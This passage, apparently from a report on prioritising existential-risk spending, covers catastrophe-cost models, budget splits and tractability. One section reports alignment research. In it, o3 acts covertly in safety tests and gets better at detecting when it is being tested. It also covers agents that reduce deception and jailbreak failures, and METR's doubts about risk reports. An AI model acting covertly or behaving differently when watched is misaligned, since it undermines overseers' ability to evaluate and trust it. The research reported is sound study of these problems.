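Someone who starts with the best single project averts the large catastrophe and scores 1.33. Averting one of the smaller catastrophes too raises the score to 1.39, but averting the other as well lowers it to 1.37, so they stop at two projects. Averting only the two smaller catastrophes would have been better. Switching to that pair would mean giving up the first project, which may be impossible if the money has already been spent.

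Ranking by *B*/*K*, the ratio of benefit to cost, would have found the best pair here, since the ratio is 2.4 for each smaller catastrophe and 2 for the large one. But this method can fail too. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, the first catastrophe has a *B* of 8 and a *K* of 0.4, a ratio of 20, and the second has a *B* of 36 and a *K* of 4, a ratio of 9. Averting only the second scores 7.4, while averting only the first, or both, scores 6.4.

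The reliable method is to calculate the score of every possible set. Seven catastrophes give 128 sets, which a computer can easily score if somebody can supply the costs and benefits.

The choice becomes simpler if society can reduce a risk partway. Martin and Pindyck consider a case in which cutting a risk in two steps costs the same as cutting it in one. Society should then rank the catastrophes by *B*/ln(1 + *K*) and avert them in that order, starting with the highest ratio and stopping when the ratio no longer exceeds 1 plus the benefits already gained. Normally, it should avert at most one partially. In the three-catastrophe example, the best plan is to avert both smaller catastrophes and about 27 percent of the large one, for a score of 1.42.

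Choosing one project at a time is therefore most likely to go wrong with all-or-nothing projects. For example, a treaty to stop dangerous AI development may achieve very little unless every major power joins, whereas a network that monitors sewage for new viruses can start in ten cities and grow.

### How large the projects have to be

In the three-catastrophe example, averting the two smaller catastrophes costs 36 percent of consumption forever, and averting all three costs 57 percent. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in a working-paper version of *Averting Catastrophes*, note that society should avert all three if the costs and benefits are small enough. Dividing every *B* and *K* by any number above 1.2 is enough, so the example only narrowly reverses the usual advice.

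However, many small projects can add up to a large one. Suppose there are many unrelated catastrophes, and that averting each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent. Society should avert 17 of them if *η* is 2, nine if *η* is 3 and six if *η* is 4. It should not avert the rest, even though averting any one of them would be worthwhile by itself.

Small projects can also crowd out a big one. Suppose *η* is 4 and society can avert many small catastrophes, each at a cost of 0.5 percent for a benefit of 1 percent. Averting a large catastrophe at a cost of 5 percent is then worthwhile only if the benefit is at least about 8.7 percent. Martin and Pindyck show that the same rule applies to projects that make good events more likely, such as basic research, so these can compete with averting catastrophes too.

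These results also depend on Martin and Pindyck's assumption that each project takes a fixed share of consumption. If the costs instead came as slower economic growth and the benefits as faster growth, society could judge each project separately. A long delay in building superintelligence might be closer to this case, since much of its cost would be forgone growth.

### An illustration with seven catastrophes

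Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven real dangers, using rough estimates of how often each would happen, how much harm it would do and how much it would cost to avert. They converted deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption. For pandemics, for example, they counted an average death rate of 3.5 percent as a 17.5 percent loss.

| Catastrophe | Average frequency | Average loss | Cost of averting it | Willingness to pay, *η* = 2 | Avert if *η* = 2? | Willingness to pay, *η* = 4 | Avert if *η* = 4? |
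|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major pandemic | every 50 years | 17.5% | 2% | 15.9% | yes | 30.9% | yes |
| Climate catastrophe | every 250 years | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | no | 18.0% | yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | every 25 years | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | yes | 14.1% | yes |
| Bioterrorism | every 25 years | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | yes | 7.9% | no |
| Floods | every 6 years | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | yes | 9.6% | yes |
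| Storms | every 7 years | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | yes | 8.2% | no |
| Earthquakes | every 33 years | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | no | 2.0% | no |

Every project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test at both levels of risk aversion in the table, but averting all seven risks is not the best choice at either level. Climate catastrophe and bioterrorism change places because a climate catastrophe is rare and severe, while bioterrorism is more frequent but does less damage. As *η* rises from 2 to 4, society's willingness to pay to avert a climate catastrophe nearly quadruples, while its willingness to pay to avert bioterrorism less than doubles. Storms drop out because the hurdle rises faster than the benefit of averting them.

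The choice can change repeatedly as risk aversion (*η*) increases. In an experiment with eight catastrophes and randomly chosen costs and benefits, the best set included the most extreme catastrophe when *η* was low, excluded it when *η* was about 3 or 4, and contained only that catastrophe when *η* was about 5. When Martin and Pindyck made all the costs and benefits ten times smaller, the ordinary test remained correct up to an *η* of 2.2 instead of 1.1.

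Ignoring the interactions would be a fairly small mistake in the seven-catastrophe illustration. If *η* is 2, averting the best five is as good as a 28 percent rise in consumption, while averting all seven is as good as a 27 percent rise. If *η* is 4, the figures are about 51 and 48 percent. Either way, averting all seven is far better than averting none, although the seven taxes together take about 16 percent of consumption.

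Errors in the estimates could have a larger effect. For nuclear terrorism, Martin and Pindyck roughly averaged two sources, one implying a 50 percent chance of an attack within ten years and the other 5 percent. At the lower rate, and with *η* = 2, society would pay only about 1 percent of consumption to avert nuclear terrorism, well below the 3 percent cost, so the project would fail even the ordinary test. Martin and Pindyck call their numbers speculative and largely illustrative. They also leave out nuclear war, asteroids and superintelligence.

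### Adding a shared solution

Martin and Pindyck allow for a project that reduces more than one risk. If the same security programme would stop both nuclear and biological terrorism, its benefit is the sum of the two *B*s. They also show that the benefit is proportional to the share of a catastrophe removed, so removing 30 percent is worth 0.3 × *B*.

These two results make it possible to extend the model to a shared solution. Suppose project 1 averts catastrophe 1 and also removes a share *s* of catastrophe 2. A separate project that removes the rest of catastrophe 2 is then worthwhile only if

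(1 − *s*) × *B*₂ / *K*₂ > 1 + *B*₁ + *s* × *B*₂

The spillover weakens the case for the separate project in two ways. It leaves less of catastrophe 2 to remove, which reduces the left side, and it already makes society better off, which raises the hurdle on the right.

In the three-catastrophe example, let project 1 target the large catastrophe and project 2 a smaller one. Without any spillover, the left side is 2.4 and the right side is 2, so society should add project 2. If project 1 also removes about 13 percent of the smaller catastrophe, both sides equal 2.08. If the spillover is any larger, project 2 is not worth funding.

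Now suppose project 1 removes the same share, *s*, of both smaller catastrophes, so that *s* is the spillover share *f* of the exposure model. If *s* is below about 7 percent, society should still avert the two smaller catastrophes and not the large one. If *s* is between 7 and 11 percent, it should fund project 1 and one of the smaller projects. If *s* is above 11 percent, it should fund only project 1.

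These thresholds are low because the projects are expensive. If every *B* and *K* were a tenth as large, project 2 would remain worthwhile until project 1 removed about 53 percent of the smaller catastrophe. For very small projects, the threshold is about 58 percent, the point where project 2's remaining benefit no longer covers its cost.

The extension also assumes that the shared solution works immediately and without fail, which nobody can promise for aligned superintelligence. Suppose project 1 would remove all three catastrophes if it worked, but society has to choose its projects before finding out whether it does. If project 1 fails, society loses the money and still faces whatever catastrophes its other projects do not avert. Society should therefore rely on project 1 only if its chance of success is above about 77 percent. Below that, averting the two smaller catastrophes by ordinary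 means is better. The required chance would be higher still if failure were itself catastrophic, as with misaligned superintelligence.

### When one measure makes another more valuable

Two measures are substitutes if using one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. In Martin and Pindyck's model, measures to avert different catastrophes are substitutes, but measures to eliminate independent extinction risks are complements.

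The difference arises because a catastrophe leaves its survivors poorer. A second danger in the background affects the value of averting the first in two opposite ways. Society will probably have less consumption left to protect, which makes averting the first less valuable. But people will probably also be poorer, so each dollar of further loss hurts them more. When *η* is above 1, the second effect is stronger. After an extinction, nobody is left for whom an extra dollar would matter more, so only the first effect remains.

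Choosing one project at a time can therefore also fail for extinction risks, but in the opposite direction. With two independent risks of 50 percent each, eliminating one adds 25 percentage points to the chance of survival, and eliminating both adds 75. If eliminating each risk costs as much as society would pay for 30 points, one project alone is too expensive, but both together are worth funding because they cost the equivalent of 60 points and add 75. Someone who considered the projects separately would wrongly reject both.

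The effect is slight for risks as small as most of Ord's estimates.

The next table lists the main ways in which measures affect each other.

| Situation | Effect of the first measure on the value of the second |
|---|---|
| The first measure takes a large share of consumption | Lower, because further spending hurts more |
| Both catastrophes leave survivors who are poorer | Lower if *η* is above 1 |
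| The first measure also removes part of the second risk | Lower, because less of the risk remains |
| Both catastrophes would cause extinction, and the risks are independent | Higher, because more people survive to benefit |
| The second measure works only with the first, such as inspections under a treaty | Higher, often by a great deal |

More than one row can apply at once. Alignment work substitutes for work against the later pandemics that an aligned superintelligence would prevent. It also complements work against earlier pandemics, since preventing one of those is worth more if humanity later survives the arrival of AI.

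### Disasters that kill

The 2015 model cannot include extinction directly. With *η* at 1 or above, zero consumption counts as an infinite loss, so society should give up almost everything to remove even a tiny chance of it. The model also assumes that catastrophes can recur, which extinction cannot. In the working paper, Martin and Pindyck consider a catastrophe that strikes at a rate of 2 percent a year and destroys a quarter of consumption on average. With *η* = 2, society would give up 25 percent of consumption to avert it if it could recur, but 14 percent if it could happen only once.

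*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) extends the analysis to disasters that kill people but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. It compares deaths with lost consumption using the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from how much people will pay for a small reduction in their chance of dying. Typical estimates are 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime consumption. At 7 times lifetime consumption and *η* = 2, each death counts as much as an 88 percent cut in one person's consumption.

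The rule that benefits add and costs multiply no longer holds in this version, because a deadly disaster separates people into the living and the dead. Society therefore has to calculate the welfare from each combination of projects directly. But the measures are still substitutes. Martin and Pindyck found that, with *η* = 3 and their lower estimates of the dangers, society would give up about 10 percent of consumption to avert future pandemics. Around 40 percent of this was due to the separate risk of deep economic slumps, so eliminating slumps would make pandemic prevention less valuable, though still well worth paying for.

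In the model, a pandemic that kills 4 percent of people is therefore much like a loss of consumption. The calculation for extinction applies only to disasters that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. A government whose pandemic programme protects against both kinds of disaster would have to estimate the two benefits separately, because preventing other catastrophes might lower one benefit and raise the other.

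Willingness to pay can also be misleading when death is likely. Martin and Pindyck mention the "dead anyway" effect, a term from earlier work by Pratt and Zeckhauser. People who will probably die soon may pay more for a given reduction in risk, because they are unlikely to be alive to enjoy any money they keep. A society that expected to be destroyed might likewise spend heavily on a measure that hardly improved its chances, because money had become less valuable to it. Its high spending would not show that the measure saved more of the future.

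### Small funders and governments

A foundation that spends a billion dollars a year uses less than one part in 100,000 of the world's economic output, so its spending has no noticeable effect on how much people consume or on the value of an extra dollar. If it funds one project against pandemics and another against nuclear war, neither changes the other's value enough to matter, so the foundation can evaluate each one separately.

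A small funder still faces the hurdle from large projects, because governments may already be carrying out those projects. But the hurdle is the same for every small project, so it does not change how they rank. When extinction risks are independent, the funder's own projects also have very little effect on each other's value. For example, reducing the risk from AI by 1 percent, from 10 to 9.9 percent, makes reducing pandemic risk only about 0.1 percent more valuable.

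A small funder must take account of a shared solution that others are paying for. If a government programme will remove half of a risk, a foundation's project against the same risk may be worth only half as much, however little the foundation spends. The complementarity between extinction risks also matters if others may greatly reduce one of them. The funder should therefore estimate each project's marginal value given what others are likely to achieve, then choose the best. A very small project can also be the missing part of a larger one, such as the technical work that makes a treaty enforceable, and the funder should then judge it together with the rest.

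Governments need to compare whole programmes when the combined cost reaches several percent of national consumption. For disasters that leave most people alive, Martin and Pindyck's model is the better guide. For extinction risks, reducing one risk may make reducing another more valuable, but a second large tax still hurts more when people have already paid the first. Neither model is enough alone in that case, so the government has to calculate survival and consumption for each combination.

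Most present spending is far below that level. The entire budget of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion in 2018. Martin and Pindyck estimated that averting pandemics would be worth $0.5 to $1.3 trillion a year to the United States, even with a much lower value for each life. A government that spends so little can begin with several clearly worthwhile projects and reconsider the combination as the total cost grows. It should be more careful with a commitment that is huge and hard to reverse, because it might later need to drop that project.

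## Estimating what effort achieves against each risk

A solution can protect against many risks and still be a poor investment if extra effort hardly makes it more likely to succeed. Suppose superintelligence will arrive in year 10 and, if aligned, will remove all the other risks, which is the best case for alignment work in the exposure model. Suppose another billion dollars could either lower the chance of misalignment from 10 to 9.99 percent or cut the other risks by 2 percent. Spending it on the other risks would then raise the chance of surviving the century more than three times as much, even though those risks would last only ten more years.

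Tractability is harder to estimate than the size of a risk, and some budgeting methods assume it is the same for every risk.

### Average and marginal tractability

A funder needs to know marginal tractability, which is what the next dollar will achieve, rather than average tractability, which is what all the work so far has achieved divided by its cost.

The average cost of reducing a risk can be far below the cost of reducing it further. Suppose total spending in a field has doubled four times, from $100 million to $1.6 billion, and each doubling has lowered the risk by two percentage points. The last $1.5 billion removed eight points, at about $190 million each. The next doubling will cost $1.6 billion and remove two points, at $800 million each. A funder who relied on the average would expect a new grant to reduce the risk by more than four times as much as it actually would.

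### A budget in proportion to the risks

Under Ord's principle of proportionality, each risk receives funding in proportion to its size. Ord intends it for cases where the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. The principle follows from the assumption that doubling the money spent on any risk cuts that risk by the same fraction, say 10 percent.

If the world spends *x* on a risk of size *p*, an extra dollar increases the spending by a fraction 1/*x*. It therefore removes about *a* × *p*/*x* of risk, where *a* is the same for every risk (about 0.15 if each doubling removes 10 percent). Moving money from one risk to another helps until an extra dollar removes the same amount from both:

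*a* × *p*₁/*x*₁ = *a* × *p*₂/*x*₂, so *x*₁/*x*₂ = *p*₁/*p*₂

With risks of 9 and 3 percent and a budget of $1.2 billion, the best split is $900 million and $300 million. If each risk received $600 million instead, an extra dollar would do three times as much against the larger one. (Strictly, *p* is the risk that remains with the spending in place.)

The rule applies to everyone's combined spending. On Ord's estimates, if the world had a single budget for AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, about 74 percent would go to AI, 25 percent to pandemics and less than 1 percent to each of the others. A small funder should give to whichever risk has funding furthest below its share, and may be right to give everything to one risk.

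### Correcting the shares for interaction

The exposure model can supply better weights than simple proportionality, which leaves out how one risk changes the value of reducing another. Let *q* be the chance of misalignment, *m* the yearly hazard from everything else, and *E* the years of exposure to that hazard. Cutting *q* by a small fraction *c* multiplies the chance of survival by about 1 + *c* × *q*/(1 − *q*), and cutting *m* by the same fraction multiplies it by about 1 + *c* × *mE*. The budget should therefore be split in proportion to *q*/(1 − *q*) and *mE*.

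If the chance of misalignment is 10 percent, its weight is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. The next table uses a hazard of 0.2 percent a year for the other risks and an assumed AI arrival in year 10.

| What aligned AI does about the other risks | Years of exposure | Weight of misalignment | Weight of the other risks | Best split of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes all of them | 10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 85% to 15% |
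| Removes half | 55 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 50% to 50% |
| Removes none | 100 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 36% to 64% |

Without the correction, a funder would compare a 10 percent risk from misalignment with an 18 percent risk from the other sources and give misalignment 36 percent of the money in every case. That split is right only if aligned AI does not reduce the other risks. With Ord's lower estimates for the other risks, misalignment's share would be about 92 percent in the top row and 54 percent in the bottom one.

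Even a shared solution that removed every later risk would not justify spending the whole budget on it. Other catastrophes can strike during the ten years before it arrives, and if hardly anyone works on preventing them, a small sum increases that work by a large percentage. But the 15 percent figure depends on how quickly returns diminish.

### How quickly returns diminish

Returns are logarithmic if each doubling of spending produces the same benefit. This differs slightly from cutting the remaining risk by the same fraction with each doubling, but it leads to the same rule of proportionality.

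Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* explains why research might behave this way. A field might have ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million. If all the problems are equally valuable, the field gets the same benefit from its first $10 million, the next $100 million and the next $1 billion.

The pattern still holds approximately when researchers know less about their problems. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, and divides its effort equally among all the unsolved ones. If returns were logarithmic, doubling the total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units would halve the value of the next unit. In this example, that value falls by a factor of only about 1.4. With 200 problems, it falls by a factor of 1.9. The logarithmic approximation is worst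 near the beginning or end of a field, or when one discovery is worth far more than the rest. The last case may apply to alignment, if a single insight would make most of the difference.

Other curves lead to very different budgets. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* notes that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, treated returns to grants as logarithmic by default but assumed that returns diminish more slowly for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. Under that assumption, doubling spending lowers the value of the next dollar by only 23 percent. If the same were true of existential risks, misalignment's share of the budget would rise from 85 to 99 percent with ten years of exposure and fall from 36 to 17 percent with a hundred, because the best budget concentrates on whichever risk ranks first when returns diminish slowly. Global health charities are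 a poor guide to research on existential risk, so these figures only show how much the split depends on the curve.

### Whether proportionality hides missing estimates

Ord devotes several chapters of *The Precipice* to the size of each risk and very little space to tractability. One criticism is that the proportionality rule then takes the place of the missing estimates. Ord credits the rule to Cotton-Barratt, but the nearest thing to it in *Areas of endeavour* is a conjecture that people who know the benefit of solving each problem, but not its difficulty, should work on all of them in proportion to the benefits. The derivation above shows that proportionality follows from equal returns, but gives no reason to think that returns are equal.

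A funder might reasonably guess that doubling the work on pandemics would remove a larger fraction of pandemic risk than doubling the work on superintelligence would remove of the risk from AI. Scientists understand how pathogens spread, and many of the remaining obstacles are in engineering and policy. Nobody has a comparable account of how a superintelligence would go wrong or what would reliably prevent it.

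Defenders of the rule can reply that large differences in difficulty may cause only small differences in tractability. Cotton-Barratt worked out a rough formula for research on a problem that might be easy or extremely hard:

value of an extra dollar = chance of success × yearly benefit / (yearly spending × ln *g*)

Here *g* is the factor by which spending may have to grow, and the chance of success is the chance of solving the problem by the time spending has grown that much. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt assumed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, and a 50 percent chance of success by the time spending had grown a hundredfold. An extra dollar would then be worth about $22. If the same chance of success required a further hundredfold increase, an extra dollar would still be worth about $11.

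Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, reaches a similar conclusion by a simpler argument. Suppose a typical problem has a 10 percent chance of being solved if the resources devoted to it double. A problem ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved with one doubling, and such opportunities are rare. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10 percent chance. Kwa thinks most problems people seriously consider are easier than this, so the tractability of nearly all of them should lie within a hundredfold range.

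Kwa's hundredfold range for what a doubling of effort achieves is useful when risks differ greatly in size. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, so a doubling of effort would achieve as much against nuclear war as against AI only if nuclear war were at the top of Kwa's range and AI at the bottom. But Ord's estimate for AI is only three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, so differences within the range could easily reverse their order.

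Accounting for differences in tractability means multiplying each weight in the corrected budget by the fraction of the risk that doubling the effort would remove. The next table shows how much this could change misalignment's share.

| Tractability | Misalignment's share with 10 years of exposure | With 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| The other risks are ten times as tractable | 36% | 5% |
| The other risks are five times as tractable | 53% | 10% |
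| Equal | 85% | 36% |
| Misalignment is ten times as tractable | 98% | 85% |

Some problems may fall outside the range. Perpetual motion is impossible, so no amount of money would help, and nobody has a plan for building a teleporter. People disagree about whether anyone has a plan for solving alignment. One commenter on Kwa's essay cited a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, that it saw no promising approach to the core of the problem.

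Another commenter called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", an assumption to use only until better information is available. When Covid appeared, doubling the budget for a vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could deliver doses to billions of people. Doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have achieved a great deal. Very neglected fields may have no projects to fund. A third commenter had looked for charities that help people adapt to extreme heat and found none to fund.

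Ord's one argument about tractability, made in a footnote, is that a given amount of effort may change the odds of a catastrophe by about the same factor whatever the risk. The same effort would then cut a 90 percent risk by a much smaller fraction than a 10 percent risk. In the corrected budget, this would change misalignment's weight from *q*/(1 − *q*) to *q*. The difference is small for a 10 percent risk, but at 90 percent the weight falls from 9 to 0.9. People who are very pessimistic about AI should therefore be less sure that reducing AI risk deserves nearly all the money.

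The replies justify starting from proportionality when someone knows nothing about tractability, but not keeping it once they have evidence about what particular work achieves.

### Resilient foods compared with AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed published comparison between two kinds of work on existential risk. Resilient foods are foods that people could produce with little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that eat natural gas. After a large nuclear war, smoke could block the sun for five to ten years. The world stores only about half a year's food, and by one estimate around 90 percent of the survivors would starve if the sun were blocked for five years.

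The researchers estimated how much of humanity's long-term potential a dollar would save if spent on preparing such foods or on AI safety. Since most of the inputs were highly uncertain, they gave each one a range and drew 32,000 combinations by computer. Denkenberger chose the inputs for one version of the model, partly from a survey of global catastrophe researchers, and Sandberg chose the food inputs for the other. Both versions used the same estimates for AI safety and assumed that donors had already spent $3 billion on it.

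| Money for resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar, when under $1 million had been spent | 400 times as good as AI safety | 100 times |
| Average over the whole programme | 20 times | 10 times |
| The hundred-millionth dollar | 6 times | 4 times |

The advantage is smaller in the lower rows of the table because the model assumes logarithmic returns. The chance that the hundred-millionth dollar would do more good than a dollar for AI safety was 84 percent in the survey version and 93 percent in Sandberg's.

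These percentages describe the spread of the inputs, many of which were guesses. Only 8 of the 32 researchers answered the survey. Two of them were authors of the paper, and four had links to the organisation that ran the survey, which works on resilient foods. On average, the respondents thought a full-scale nuclear war would destroy 42 percent of humanity's long-term potential, while Sandberg's average was 7 percent. For a disaster that reduced the world's food by a tenth, the respondents' average was 13 percent and Sandberg's was 0.03 percent.

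Nuclear war is a far greater danger in both versions than in Ord's estimate. In the survey version, the chance of war is about 0.6 percent a year. If each war destroyed 42 percent of humanity's potential, the expected loss over a century would be roughly 200 times Ord's 1 in 1,000. On Sandberg's figures, it would be about 35 times Ord's. Part of the gap may exist because Ord treats the indirect effects of war separately, as a risk factor.

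For AI safety, the important guess is what share of AI catastrophes would be prevented by doubling all the work on it. The average was 3 percent, with a range from 0.1 to 10 percent. That range is as wide as the one Kwa proposed for nearly all problems. If the average were 10 percent, as in Kwa's typical case, the hundred-millionth dollar for resilient foods would be only 1.8 times as good as AI safety in the survey version and 1.2 times in Sandberg's.

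Denkenberger and colleagues say that reversing their result required moving the three to five most important inputs to their pessimistic ends at once. But an early superintelligence could go much of the way toward reversing it on its own. They acknowledge that it would end the value of resilient foods early, either by destroying humanity or by providing better ways to survive a famine. The preparations last about 20 years on average in the survey version and 75 years in Sandberg's. If an aligned superintelligence removed the danger after ten years, resilient foods would lose about half their value in the survey version and more than four-fifths in Sandberg's, where the hundred-millionth dollar spent on them would then do less good than spending it on AI safety. Ten years is below the 30 to 150 years that Sandberg considered. In both versions, the next dollar would still have done far more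 good if spent on resilient foods, because so little had been spent on them before.

The comparison is therefore good evidence that at least the first few million dollars can achieve more in a very neglected field than against a larger risk, but much weaker evidence about where the hundred-millionth dollar should go.

### Effort that does nothing, or harm

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published a model in 2023 that compares work on existential risk with global health and animal welfare. Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity, and the model samples 150,000 combinations of values from those ranges. It also simulates at random whether each project succeeds, fails or backfires, instead of reducing the project's value by the average chance of failure.

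In Rethink Priorities' simulations, most projects to reduce existential risk have no effect. With the default settings, a very large project on AI misalignment has a 97.3 percent chance of no effect, about a 1.9 percent chance of reducing the risk and about a 0.8 percent chance of increasing it. When Rethink Priorities counted a long future, the average value switched between positive and negative from one run to the next, even with 150,000 draws. It became stable only after billions of draws.

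Much of this instability comes from uncertainty about how long humanity will last and how fast it will spread through space. These questions matter when a funder compares existential risks with malaria, but they largely cancel when the choice is between AI and pandemics, because they affect all existential risks in much the same way. A project's chance of doing harm still affects that choice. If a project is 70 percent likely to reduce a risk and 30 percent likely to raise it by the same amount, its expected value is 40 percent of that of a project certain to reduce the risk by that amount.

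For some kinds of work, the chance of harm may be higher still. According to a comment on Kwa's essay, Luke Muehlhauser, who has made grants in AI governance, thought that almost all the projects he examined there were as likely to do harm as good. If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, the expected value of such a project is zero, however big the problem. Rethink Priorities also warns that its model draws each input independently. If the projects most likely to backfire are also those with the most influence, the model will overestimate their value.

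### Whether alignment yields to effort

Effort can do a lot to reduce how often today's models deceive or flatter people, as researchers measure it, but nobody can measure how far alignment research has lowered the chance of a fatal failure.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written rules against deception. The share of tests in which the model acted covertly fell from 13 to 0.4 percent, but some of that drop occurred because the trained model more often detected that it was being tested.

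AI can now do some of this research. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that retrains language models to remove a given fault with little human help, and used it to reduce flattery and political bias. In another 2026 experiment, Anthropic ran nine AI researchers in parallel for a total of 800 hours on a problem where a score of 1 meant doing as well as a model trained on correct answers. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that a human safety researcher costs $6 million over a career, or about $75 an hour for forty years of full-time work. An hour of AI research may be worth more or less than an hour of human research, but a funder can buy it without waiting years to train anyone.

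In a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known failures to correct in small language models. The failures included deception, flattery and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. The agents invented training methods and data, tested them on public benchmarks and tried again. They reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' other abilities.

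The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap in safety scores on deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. Starting the agents with ideas from experienced researchers did not improve their results.

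This is strong evidence that failures are tractable when people can define and measure them. The agents needed a benchmark to check whether each attempt had worked. A superintelligence might hide its goals or fail in a way that no smaller model does, and the agents would then have no score to improve. The effect on the overall risk depends on how much of that risk comes from failures researchers can measure. Removing 85 percent of the measurable part would cut the total by 17 percent if that part makes up 20 percent of the risk, and by 68 percent if it makes up 80 percent.

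Outside reviewers have been less encouraged by the overall state of alignment. In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

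If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is little evidence that alignment work is tractable. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research and development.

Slow progress would be hard to interpret too. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a person dividing effort between pursuing existing ideas and looking for new ones. A failure could mean that the idea was bad or that the problem is hard. In alignment, one method's failure to reveal an AI model's goals may therefore be weak evidence about whether a different method would succeed. Funders should see several unrelated approaches fail before they conclude that more money would be wasted.

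### Progress against pandemics

Work on pandemics has more results that people can physically check. In 2022, Eadie and colleagues continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber and switched on lamps that emit far-ultraviolet light, which barely penetrates skin. The number of live bacteria in the air fell by about 98 percent. The updated DNA-screening software that Microsoft researchers helped develop is another measurable improvement.

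These methods have an advantage over alignment methods because their targets already exist or resemble things that do. Ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of new germs as well as old ones. An alignment method has to work on a superintelligence that nobody has built and that might behave differently when it knows people are testing it.

However, a measure can succeed in a chamber or on a screening test and still do little to lower the risk of extinction. Covid killed millions of people even though vaccines were developed in record time. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected safeguards on AI models and DNA screening to cancel most of the extra epidemic risk from AI, but their forecast was about disasters much smaller than extinction. Denkenberger and colleagues cite one estimate in which biosecurity was much less cost-effective than either AI safety or resilient foods,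 though they call that estimate very conservative.

Returns on this work may also not be logarithmic. Fitting lamps in twice as many buildings costs about twice as much and protects about twice as many rooms, so returns could be close to linear, or even increase. If each infected person infects three others, an epidemic keeps growing until protective measures cut transmission by two-thirds. A programme that achieves half of that cut will slow the disease, but the second half may do more good because it stops the epidemic from growing. A funder who spread money in proportion to the risks might then stop paying for lamps just before they became most useful.

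Better estimates of marginal tractability would have to come from trials. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest treating the first money spent in a field partly as a way to learn whether more is justified. For pandemics, a funder could pay for lamps in some schools and compare infections with those in similar schools nearby. For alignment, one team could secretly train faults into language models while other teams looked for them, some with twice the money and computing power of the rest. The number of extra faults the richer teams found would show what doubling the effort achieves, at least against faults that people know how to plant.

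## Objections to comparing risks by expected value

Most of the comparisons so far have measured work on existential risk by how much it raises humanity's chance of survival. That is usually enough to choose between work on AI and work on pandemics, but comparing either with malaria nets also requires an estimate of how much survival is worth. Expected value calculations use that estimate, multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. Critics object both to the values people put in and to the method itself.

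### What surviving this century is worth

Ord devised a simple model of the value of the future, which Thomas Adamczewski and the philosopher David Thorstad developed further. Each century of human existence is worth *v*, and in each century humanity has the same chance *r* of going extinct. Counting only the centuries that humanity survives, the future is worth

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + ... = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

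If *r* is 20 percent, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. If *r* is 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose some work cuts this century's risk by a fraction *c* and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *cr*. Survivors get this century's *v* and also the future after it, and the two add up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

*cr* × *v*/*r* = *cv*

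The value of reducing this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on *r*. If *r* is high, the work prevents more catastrophes, but the future it saves is proportionally shorter. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1, and even eliminating it is worth only one century.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses this result to argue against people who think both that existential risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. If the work removes a fixed amount of risk instead of a fixed fraction, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 0.2 percent a century, but only 0.005*v* when the risk is 20 percent.

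More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the risk is 20 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1*v* in the basic model. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century too would be worth about 0.56*v*. If the value of a century grew with the square of the time elapsed, so that the tenth century was worth a hundred times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk alone by a tenth would be worth 4.5*v*.

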